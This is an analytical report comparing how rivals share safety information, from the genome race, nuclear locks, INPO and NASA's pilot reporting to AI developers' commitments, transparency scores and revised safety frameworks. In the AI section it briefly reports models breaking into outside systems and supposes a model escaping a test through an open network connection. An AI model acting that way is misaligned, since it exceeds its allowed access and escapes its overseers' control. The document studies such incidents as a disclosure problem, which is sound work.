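The public genome project brought its target date forward to 2003 and promised an earlier draft, a change that many observers attributed to Celera's entry. It had previously aimed for a near-perfect sequence, but now it wanted to put an incomplete draft covering most of the genome in the public domain as soon as possible. Competition therefore made the project disclose sooner, but in a rougher form.

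The rule of releasing data within a day probably survived because publishing was also a way to compete. Once the public project had posted a gene, Celera could no longer charge for exclusive access to it. The project lost little by publishing, since it had no data to sell. A company that sells access to its models is in a position more like Celera's, and has more to lose by giving its methods away.

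Celera and the public project published their drafts together in February 2001. Anyone could view Celera's data on its website or on a free DVD after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially. Academics could use it for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, while universities and non-profit institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew that the public project would release everything by 2003, but Venter said they paid because they "didn't want to wait for it."

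Williams measured how these restrictions affected later research. Of 27,882 genes, 1,682 were available only from Celera for a time. By 2009, the average Celera gene had appeared in 1.2 scientific papers linking it to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. But part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical value, so Celera's genes may have been less promising from the start.

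To deal with this, Williams followed the same genes before and after Celera's restrictions ended. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with the 635 it released in 2003. The number of earlier papers about a gene did not predict which group it fell into, so the two groups were probably similar. She concludes from her tests that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. The effect on papers was larger, about 45% of the average, when she followed the same genes over time.

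The damage also outlasted the restrictions. Researchers soon published at similar rates on both groups of Celera genes, but they still knew less about the group released in 2003. Her results are consistent with an extra year of restriction permanently setting research back by a year.

Celera may still have done more good than harm, because if its entry sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, research on every gene could start sooner. Williams compares Celera's restrictions with a scenario where Celera still entered but its data was free. Her result matters for AI because developers can also publish on restrictive terms. A company that offers a safety method only under licence has disclosed it, but fewer people may use it than if the company had simply posted it online.

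### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons assigned to NATO forces. Until then, the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other very little about how they controlled their weapons. Each thought the other's victory would be a disaster, but both had reason to fear that an accident or a rogue officer could start a war neither wanted.

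American officials began letting the Soviets know about the locks. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described them in a public speech intended partly for a Soviet audience. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the United States wanted to keep competitors "safer to assure its own safety".

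The earlier disclosure calculation would not have predicted this, because it leaves out accidents that do harm before anyone wins. A stolen or accidentally fired Soviet weapon could have killed Americans whichever side was ahead. The spillover to military capability was also small, since a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. A government that trusted its locks might have kept more weapons ready to fire, but that danger seems smaller than the danger of having no locks.

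*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares four cases in which the United States either shared or withheld safety and security technology. American officials shared basic technology with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963. They withheld more complex technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003, but shared it with Russia between 1994 and 2007. Hostility alone cannot explain this pattern, because the Soviet Union of the early 1960s was a more dangerous enemy than Pakistan.

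Ding's explanation is that some safety technologies are much harder to share than others. An official can explain the idea of a coded lock in a speech, and the other side's engineers can design their own. More complex systems depend on tacit knowledge, which is practical, learned by working together, and rarely possible to write down in full. To pass it on, weapons scientists must work in close contact and help one another without revealing secrets about the weapons themselves. This requires trust, which comes from earlier technical cooperation. American and Russian scientists had built enough trust by the mid-1990s.

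Four cases are too few to rule out explanations other than this one. For example, American accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage in 1999 would have made sharing with China politically difficult even if the technology had been simple. But this explanation fits the difference between telling a rival about a jailbreak, which takes a message, and teaching it a complicated safety method, which may take months of work between engineers who also know how to make models more capable.

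RAND suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China on AI, which could help China advance its capabilities, and concentrate on incident reporting or procedures for managing risk. But accident reports can be embarrassing, so governments might be reluctant to share them. RAND also agrees with Ding that experts need to start meeting before cooperation becomes urgent.

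Even established safety contacts can weaken when rivalry grows. In 2016, China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. The organisation helps run those meetings and so has an interest in their continuing, but its account of the official breakdown is less encouraging than the story of the locks.

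### The missile gap

The Soviet Union disclosed almost nothing reliable about its long-range missiles in the late 1950s. After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviets had more of them than the United States, or soon would. Khrushchev encouraged this belief with boasts, such as his claim that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages. Accurate figures would have exposed Soviet weakness, so he had good reason to keep them secret.

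Secrecy made the false belief hard to disprove. American spy planes began photographing the Soviet Union in 1956 but covered only parts of it, so when they found few missiles, analysts who expected many could argue that the rest were somewhere else. High estimates also helped the US Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, and Kennedy, who used the supposed gap to attack the government in the 1960 presidential campaign. The American build-up then gave the Soviet Union another reason to hide how far behind it was.

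The beliefs changed because the Americans got better pictures, not because the Soviets became more open. Satellites began returning photographs in August 1960 and soon covered far more territory than the planes had. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, still above the real figure of four. In October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly announced that the United States was ahead.

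Better information ended the fear of a missile gap, but the build-up continued. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which suggests that budgets and military plans kept the build-up going. The announcement may also have alarmed the Soviets by showing them that the Americans knew of their weakness. Historians often cite this weakness as one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a rival that learns it is far behind takes fewer risks, but Khrushchev took a bigger risk.

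Satellites became more useful for arms control a decade later. In 1972 the two countries signed agreements limiting some of their nuclear forces, and each promised not to interfere with the satellites used to check compliance. Neither had to rely on the other to report its number of missile silos. AI developers can test a rival's released models, but they have no comparable way to observe its unreleased systems or near misses.

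### What ordinary researchers do

Jerry Thursby and colleagues asked 7,103 academic researchers in nine fields whether they revealed results before publishing them. In all but two fields, more did than did not, according to the summary in Digital Scholarship's *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results*. But some who presented their work in public left out crucial results, and their audiences might not have known.

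Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* reports that only about 40% of computer scientists and 55% of engineers said they shared results before final publication. Competition may be one reason, but publishers in some fields also restrict early sharing, according to Carol Tenopir, an information scientist quoted in the article. The computer science figure may be a poor guide to AI researchers, who routinely post papers online before formal publication.

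Thursby and colleagues relate about 70% of the variation between fields to differences in what researchers believe about norms, competition and commercialisation. Because the figure combines all three, it does not isolate the effect of competition. Competition can also encourage disclosure. Some researchers said they revealed results to deter others from working on exactly the same problem, much as the leader does in Gill's model.

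Evidence from biology points more clearly towards secrecy. *Sharing Among Competing Researchers* (Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) tested game-theoretic models on a survey of bioscientists in Germany and the United Kingdom. Scientists who faced more competition shared less, both when a colleague asked for specific information or materials and when they presented new results in an open forum. This is a correlation, and competitive fields may differ from others in ways that also affect sharing. The stakes were also much lower than in a race for survival. A scientist who loses to a rival may miss out on a paper or a grant, so the survey is weak evidence of how people behave when they fear a catastrophe.

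### How much famous cases can prove

People remember these races because something dramatic happened in them. If rivals had quietly exchanged safety information for years, or a company had hidden an accident that nobody ever discovered, the story would not have become famous. Some of the rivals in these cases did keep disclosing, but the cases can't show how often rivals keep disclosing during a race, or how likely AI developers are to do so.

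Too many things also changed at once in these cases to isolate the effect of race pressure. American physicists accepted secrecy when they feared a German bomb, but by then Breit had also found a plan that was easier to enforce. The genome project stayed open under competition, but its funders required openness. None of the cases involved several private companies that each believed losing would be catastrophic, so even the closest case doesn't fully match the AI developers' situation.

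The cases are most useful for ruling out simple claims. The locks show that bitter enemies sometimes share safety knowledge, and the genome project shows that competition doesn't always make people more secretive. The fission papers show that an open scientific culture may not last. Only 14 months passed between Joliot's refusal to keep his results secret and the committee that stopped American physicists from publishing theirs.

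## Why do rivals in some industries report accidents to one another?

Some industries routinely report mistakes. American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants and compare the results, and pilots report their own errors to NASA. Both systems have run for more than 45 years, so they are better evidence of how disclosure can last than a few famous races are. But the companies involved do not expect one of them to take the whole market, and a programme with similar aims in the chemical industry seems to have achieved little.

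### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania damaged a reactor's fuel. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects their plants and passes on what it learns. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged ever since. INPO now has 22 members, according to its own account in the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

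INPO's inspection teams include staff from other companies. After each visit, the company that runs the plant receives a written report and an overall score. Members also send INPO details of breakdowns and mistakes, which INPO writes up with recommendations for all members. INPO executive Jeff Place says in an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), that about 60 people on loan from the industry work alongside 300 permanent staff. Those on loan can take what they learn back to their own plants.

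Members must keep INPO's reports confidential, and INPO expects them not to use the information to gain a competitive advantage. But at a closed session each year, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of their companies from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. A badly run company is therefore embarrassed in front of its peers, but its customers don't see the ranking.

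Poor inspection results also raise a company's insurance costs, because INPO gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by the industry. If NEIL runs short of money, it can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, although it has never done so, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best affirms credit ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and subsidiaries*. Each company therefore has a financial interest in how the others run their plants. Jack Devanney, who writes an opinion blog on nuclear power, argues that membership in INPO is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

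If a member ignores a serious safety problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the member's chief executive and then with the member's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the member. If a company has broken federal rules and not told the NRC, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

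Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives the best-known explanation of why competing nuclear companies cooperated on safety. An accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against every plant, so even the best-run company was hostage to the worst-run one. Rees based the book on well over 100 interviews. He describes safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling and credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with much of the change that followed.

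American plants now perform well. INPO reports that radiation doses and workplace accidents are near their lowest levels ever, although emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. The NRC put 85 of the country's 94 reactors in its top category for 2024, according to Nuclear News' *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025). NEI, the industry's main lobby group, claims in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* that risk at a range of plants fell by a factor of three to seven.

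These figures don't isolate INPO's effect. Every company joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also supervised the plants throughout, and companies had a commercial reason to avoid breakdowns, since a plant earns nothing while it is shut.

Confidentiality also makes INPO's claims hard to check. Under its current strategy, INPO aims to halve the number of events that could lead to something worse. In January 2025 it described this goal as "challenging", but a year later Place said that the industry had beaten its target every year. Both statements could be true, but outsiders cannot see the reports they would need to check them.

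### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the details on to pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

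The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. The agency could fine pilots or suspend their licences. It recognised that this enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

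In return for a report, the FAA waives the penalty for breaking a rule. It can still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
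- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The waiver therefore protects people who report near misses and honest mistakes, but not those who cause accidents or break rules on purpose. Staying silent is also risky, because a pilot who doesn't report a mistake has no protection if the FAA learns of it from someone else.

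The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then sends the strip back to the reporter as proof of filing. It removes all identifying details from the account and destroys the original, so it keeps no record of who sent the report.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. It averaged about 11,000 a month in the first half of 2025, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846, about half from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 safety alerts. Most alerts concern ordinary problems. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not see in bad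 weather.

These numbers can't measure how safe flying is. More reports could mean more mistakes or more people willing to admit them, and NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

Unlike INPO, the ASRS lets individual pilots decide whether to disclose. An airline might want to hide a near miss from its competitors, but its pilots can still report it, and they have a personal reason to do so because reporting can help protect their licences. The system therefore does not depend on airlines trusting one another.

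### A chemical industry code with no real penalties

Chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, many Americans blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

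The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The program's principles include promptly reporting hazards to officials and the public, and sharing experience with other companies. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the code, but had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

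King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They studied 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, using reports that companies had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of production.

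Members did not improve faster than non-members. In one analysis of whole companies, members improved more slowly, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme brought no visible benefit than that it slowed members' improvement.

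The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members increased their annual rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

Members also polluted more than non-members to begin with. King and Lenox explain this as adverse selection, which happens when a scheme appeals most to those it should keep out. A company with a bad record faces more lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, so it gains more than a clean company from a membership that makes it look like everyone else. The clean company also ends up grouped with polluters. Without inspections or a real threat of expulsion, a polluter can join and change nothing. Once membership has eased the pressure on it, it may even make less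 effort than before, which economists call moral hazard.

The study supports this explanation only partly. Companies already in the trade association had to adopt the programme, so the programme can't have attracted them. Companies that joined later were also dirtier than those that stayed out, which fits the explanation better, but so were companies that left the programme. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly. And the study measured pollution, not whether companies told one another about accidents.

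King and Lenox think INPO did better because it had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish a company that cheated. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge each company. In 2010, the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a body like INPO for the oil industry. Its co-chairman said this would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

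### Engineers who help their competitors

Some rivals help one another without any organisation. Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988) describes a 1987 study of American minimills, which make steel from scrap. He interviewed managers at the four largest companies, six chosen at random, and Quanex, which others had named as unusual. All except Quanex traded technical know-how with other companies, sometimes direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment.

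The engineers expected something in return, though they kept no exact accounts. They helped people who knew enough to be useful later, and refused to reveal anything vital to their own company. Managers at Chaparral, one of the largest minimill companies, said they would not let a competitor into their plant unless it let them into its own. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the other minimills and that its real competitors were specialty steel makers, among whom secrecy was normal.

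Von Hippel explains this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that A and B each know one useful thing that the other doesn't. Each piece of know-how is worth v to a company whose rival also has it, and an extra x if the rival does not. The payoffs are then:

- If both share, each gets 2v.
- If neither shares, each gets v + x.
- If only one shares, it gets v and the other gets 2v + x.

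If v is larger than x, both companies do better when both share than when both keep quiet, and the prospect of future exchanges can keep them sharing. The formula for the monthly game then requires each company to put a weight of at least x/v on the next exchange. If v is 3 and x is 1, a weight of one third is enough. If x is larger than v, both companies do better when both keep quiet, so the prospect of future exchanges gives them no reason to start sharing.

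Most know-how gives a company only a small advantage over rivals that lack it. For example, a maker of waferboard, a wood product similar to plywood, had a machine that kept jamming. A competitor explained how to prevent the jams by controlling the moisture in the wood. The advice was convenient, but the first company could have kept clearing the machine by hand or found the answer itself.

A deadline can give rivals more reason to withhold know-how. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally shared most know-how freely. When a competition for an important government contract approached, they stopped sharing anything that might affect who won, because a rival no longer had time to work it out alone. They shared the same know-how again after the government awarded the contract. This evidence comes from a few informal interviews, but it covers the same people before,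 during and after a contest with one winner.

### Do AI developers have the same reasons to report?

The table compares the four cases. The entries on reputation and competition are rough judgements.

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Chemicals | Steel minimills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Pace of competition | Slow | Steady, with no final winner | Steady, with no final winner | Steady, with no final winner |
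| Independent recipient | INPO, whose board consists mainly of members' chief executives | NASA | None | None |
| Protection for reporters | Confidential reports | No names, and no FAA penalty for honest mistakes | Little | Personal trust |
| Sanction for silence | Suspension, higher insurance costs, referral to the regulator | Loss of protection if the FAA finds out | None in practice | No more help from others |

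AI developers partly share a reputation. When one testing firm found that four developers' models had broken into outside systems, people had reason to blame the industry and not just one company. But AI customers can switch to a competitor much more easily than a household can stop using power from a particular reactor, so one developer's accident may also bring its rivals new business. The chemical industry shows that a shared reputation isn't enough. Pollution hurt its companies mainly by damaging public opinion of them, so their association could try to improve that opinion instead of reducing pollution.

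An independent recipient for accident reports would be harder to design for AI than for aviation. Developers would be reluctant to report to a government agency that could punish them, as pilots were with the FAA. NASA can keep pilots who report anonymous because there are thousands of pilots, but there are so few leading AI developers that a rival could probably guess which one had an accident from the technical details. INPO, the nuclear industry's body, has only 22 members and relies more on keeping information inside the group. A similar body for AI would have to let developers learn about each other's failures, which is a difficulty for any proposed AI incident exchange.

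Pilots value immunity because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licences. AI engineers don't need a licence, so a regulator has no such penalty to waive. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs, while their employers fear lawsuits. Protection would have to cover those risks, much as some laws protect companies that share information about cyber threats. A waiver with the FAA's exclusions would cover an engineer who made a mistake setting up a test. It would not cover executives who went ahead with the test after staff warned them that nobody was monitoring it properly, or anyone once the mistake had caused an accident.

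AI developers probably most lack a penalty for not reporting accidents. A developer that stopped sharing would lose its rivals' warnings, but it could keep selling its models. A nuclear company suspended by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations might struggle to get insurance and would have to explain itself to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Without a similar penalty, an association of AI developers could attract members that want the reputation of belonging but don't intend to report their accidents.

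Airlines and utilities don't expect one winner to take the market, which is the most serious reason to doubt that AI developers would behave like them. Many utilities long served separate regions and barely competed at all. Von Hippel notes that such companies share know-how extensively, as his model predicts, because they gain almost nothing by keeping it to themselves. INPO says its members continued to support it after deregulation brought more competition, but competing to sell electricity is still very different from racing to take a whole market.

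If AI developers believe they are in that kind of race, x could be far larger than v for any research that might decide the race. The aerospace engineers stopped sharing when only a contract was at stake, and they could start again because there would be other contracts. Developers who expect a single race with one winner have no later round in which to resume sharing.

This objection is weaker for accident reports. The aerospace engineers held back only what might affect who won. If a developer reports that its model escaped from a test because someone had left a network connection open, rivals can avoid the same mistake but learn little about building a better model. As in the disclosure calculation, the main obstacles to such a report are embarrassment and legal risk. Confidentiality and immunity can reduce both, but they can't reduce a developer's fear that its rival will win.

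INPO now faces a milder version of this problem. Companies developing new kinds of reactor compete for investors and protect their designs, so INPO is drafting the nondisclosure agreements it needs before it can talk to some of them. Place says INPO has had little communication with others, many of which are working on very small reactors. A serious accident at any of these companies would cause trouble for the whole industry, but that shared risk has not yet led all of them to work with INPO.

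## Have AI developers kept their promises to publish safety information?

No body like INPO inspects AI developers, but they have publicly promised to disclose safety information, and researchers have checked many of those promises. The leading developers still publish safety reports, although some have come late and outsiders can verify little of what is in them. They have retreated further from their promises to stop if their models become too dangerous, and some of the new terms explicitly depend on what rivals do.

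### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the wording. The companies agreed to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and to include the results of safety tests as far as it was responsible to publish them. They also agreed to work towards telling one another and governments about "dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards".

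These promises did not specify who would hold the companies accountable, as noted in an Associated Press article carried in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). They also set no deadline for a report. Wang and colleagues divide the commitments into 30 parts, none of which requires a company to report its own accidents, the kind of information that developers find most embarrassing.

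AI companies made their next set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and more organisations joined later, according to the British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, they promised to show how they were keeping their commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They also promised to explain any changes to their approach in public updates.

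The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) examined nine developers and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had both signed the Seoul commitments, so by June 2026 they were more than a year late. The promise to explain changes to a framework is harder to check than the promise to publish one, but *Silent Revision*, the study of unannounced edits to such frameworks, suggests that developers have not consistently explained their changes.

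Some developers were also slow to keep a promise to a government. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had still not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### How well did they keep the White House commitments?

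Wang and colleagues turned the 30 parts into yes-or-no tests and applied them to all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every test. They agreed about three quarters of the time, which gives some idea of how vague the commitments are, and settled the rest by discussion.

On average, the companies passed 53% of the tests, with scores ranging from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI). The average for public reporting alone was 64%. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations.

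The average for information sharing was 53%:

- Every company belonged to some forum for developing safety standards, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.
- Nine showed that they shared information with other companies beyond what they told the public.
- Seven belonged to a forum that shared information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum (FMF).
- Two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models.

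A failed test here means only that a company published no evidence. A company could fail without breaking its word, because the companies had promised to publish safety reports but not proof of what they told one another privately. Wang and colleagues also scored generously in places, giving credit for a step in the right direction even when the company did something contradictory elsewhere.

The six members of the FMF ranked in the top six, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. They include the developers most clearly racing to build the most capable models, so racing had not made them less open than companies such as Adobe or Salesforce. But they are larger and more closely watched, and the commitments suited their business better, since some of the other companies barely build models of their own. The study covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether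 the racing developers were more open before the race intensified.

### Is openness declining?

Researchers have scored developers three times for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, awarding up to 100 points for disclosures about training data, computing power, risks, usage and other matters. The average score rose from 37 in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to 58 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), then fell to just under 41 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a result announced in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

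The researchers changed the test, however, so the averages are not directly comparable. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered and nine were the same as the year before. Some questions were deliberately stricter. Previously, a developer could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

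The researchers also changed how they collected information. In 2023 they searched for it themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies used these to disclose facts they had not published before, which produced much of the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 only seven of the 23 companies they approached sent a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. The researchers searched for information on the other six developers they scored.

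Even so, the method probably doesn't explain the whole decline. IBM scored 95 on the harder 2025 test, ten points above the highest score any developer got in 2024. AI21 Labs, another relatively open developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but didn't for its 2025 model. The drop in participation is itself a loss of voluntary disclosure. Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

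The kind of information developers withheld matters as much as the amount. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned 60% of the available points on risks and 80% on safeguards, but none on computing power. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, with 44% on computing power and 20% on both risks and safeguards. The two American companies' choices fit the disclosure calculation, in which a company loses less by describing its safeguards than by revealing how it got ahead. The Index suggests that companies may keep quiet about computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage. The reason it gives for training data is that developers are fighting copyright lawsuits.

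More recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It collects public evidence and companies' answers to a survey, then asks independent experts to grade each company in six areas. The July 2026 edition had seven reviewers and used evidence up to 3 June. The table compares its information-sharing grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and shows each company's change in the Transparency Index.

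| Developer | Transparency Index, change from 2024 to 2025 (points) | Information sharing, December 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | A− | B+ |
| OpenAI | −14 | B | B− |
| Google | −6 | C | B− |
| Meta | −29 | D− | D+ |
| xAI | Not scored in 2024 | C | D |
| Mistral | −37 | Not graded | D− |

Six of the eight companies in both editions of the institute's index received a lower grade for information sharing in 2026, while Google DeepMind and Meta received a higher one. The institute added no tests in this area, so new tests can't explain the differences. But reviewers choose how much weight to give each test, and one reviewer was new, so a fall from A− to B+ may not reflect any change by the company. The grade also covers more than disclosure, so a company can improve it by supporting AI regulation or endorsing a call to prohibit the development of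 superintelligence.

The leaders look steadier over a longer period and across all six areas. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic an overall score of 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76, where 4.0 is an A. A year later their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, while xAI's had fallen from 1.23 to 0.65. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the index began, a lapse that, unlike the grades, is not a matter of judgement. The grades suggest a widening gap between the leaders and the rest more than a general collapse.

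### Reports that came late or not at all

In the spring of 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a model without a system card. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, to the public on 25 March and published a model card, its name for a system card, about 22 days later. It told the news site TechCrunch that it had held the card back because the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and told TechCrunch that the model would not get its own system card because it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence).

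Both explanations have some merit. An experimental release lets a company find problems before it finishes its report, and writing a full report on every minor model would take staff away from testing the most important ones. But the public could already use Google's "experimental" model, and the label did not reduce any danger it posed. For three weeks, outside researchers had to judge it without Google's test results.

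It is hard to say whether either company broke its White House promise. Google did publish, and the promise had no deadline. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads the July 2023 text, which covered models more powerful than "any currently released models, including GPT-4". GPT-4.1 was more powerful than the GPT-4 of 2023, but not than the best models of April 2025. OpenAI therefore owed a report if the standard stays fixed at 2023 models, but not if it rises as better models are released. A company under pressure to release quickly will prefer the second reading.

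The race plausibly contributed to Google's delay. Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry. If safety reports still take as long as before, they will arrive late unless the company holds models back for them, so the delay could have happened without any decision to hide information. OpenAI's omission looks more like a judgement about which models deserve a report, and there is less reason to blame competition for it.

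By 2026, some of the delay in disclosure occurred while companies were using their models internally, before public release. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI finished outside testing of its model only after its own staff had used it widely for a period. So even a system card published on the day of release can come weeks after the risk began, especially if the model can act on a company's internal systems. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so its rivals may have done the same or worse.

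### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The revision allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would announce the adjustment publicly, and would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

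There is a reasonable case for this, because OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding help if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. OpenAI has also promised to announce any adjustment, so the public would learn that a race to lower standards had begun. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the conditions were met. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute objected that developers in general no longer have to apply their rules strictly when competitors don't, and the institute warned that this encourages "a collective race to the bottom".

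The clause also makes OpenAI's safeguards depend on how open its rivals are, because OpenAI can't use it fairly without knowing what safeguards they have. If a rival kept good safeguards secret, OpenAI might think it had none and relax its own requirements without good reason.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The leading AI developer tends to change within weeks, so Anthropic may rarely have a significant lead.

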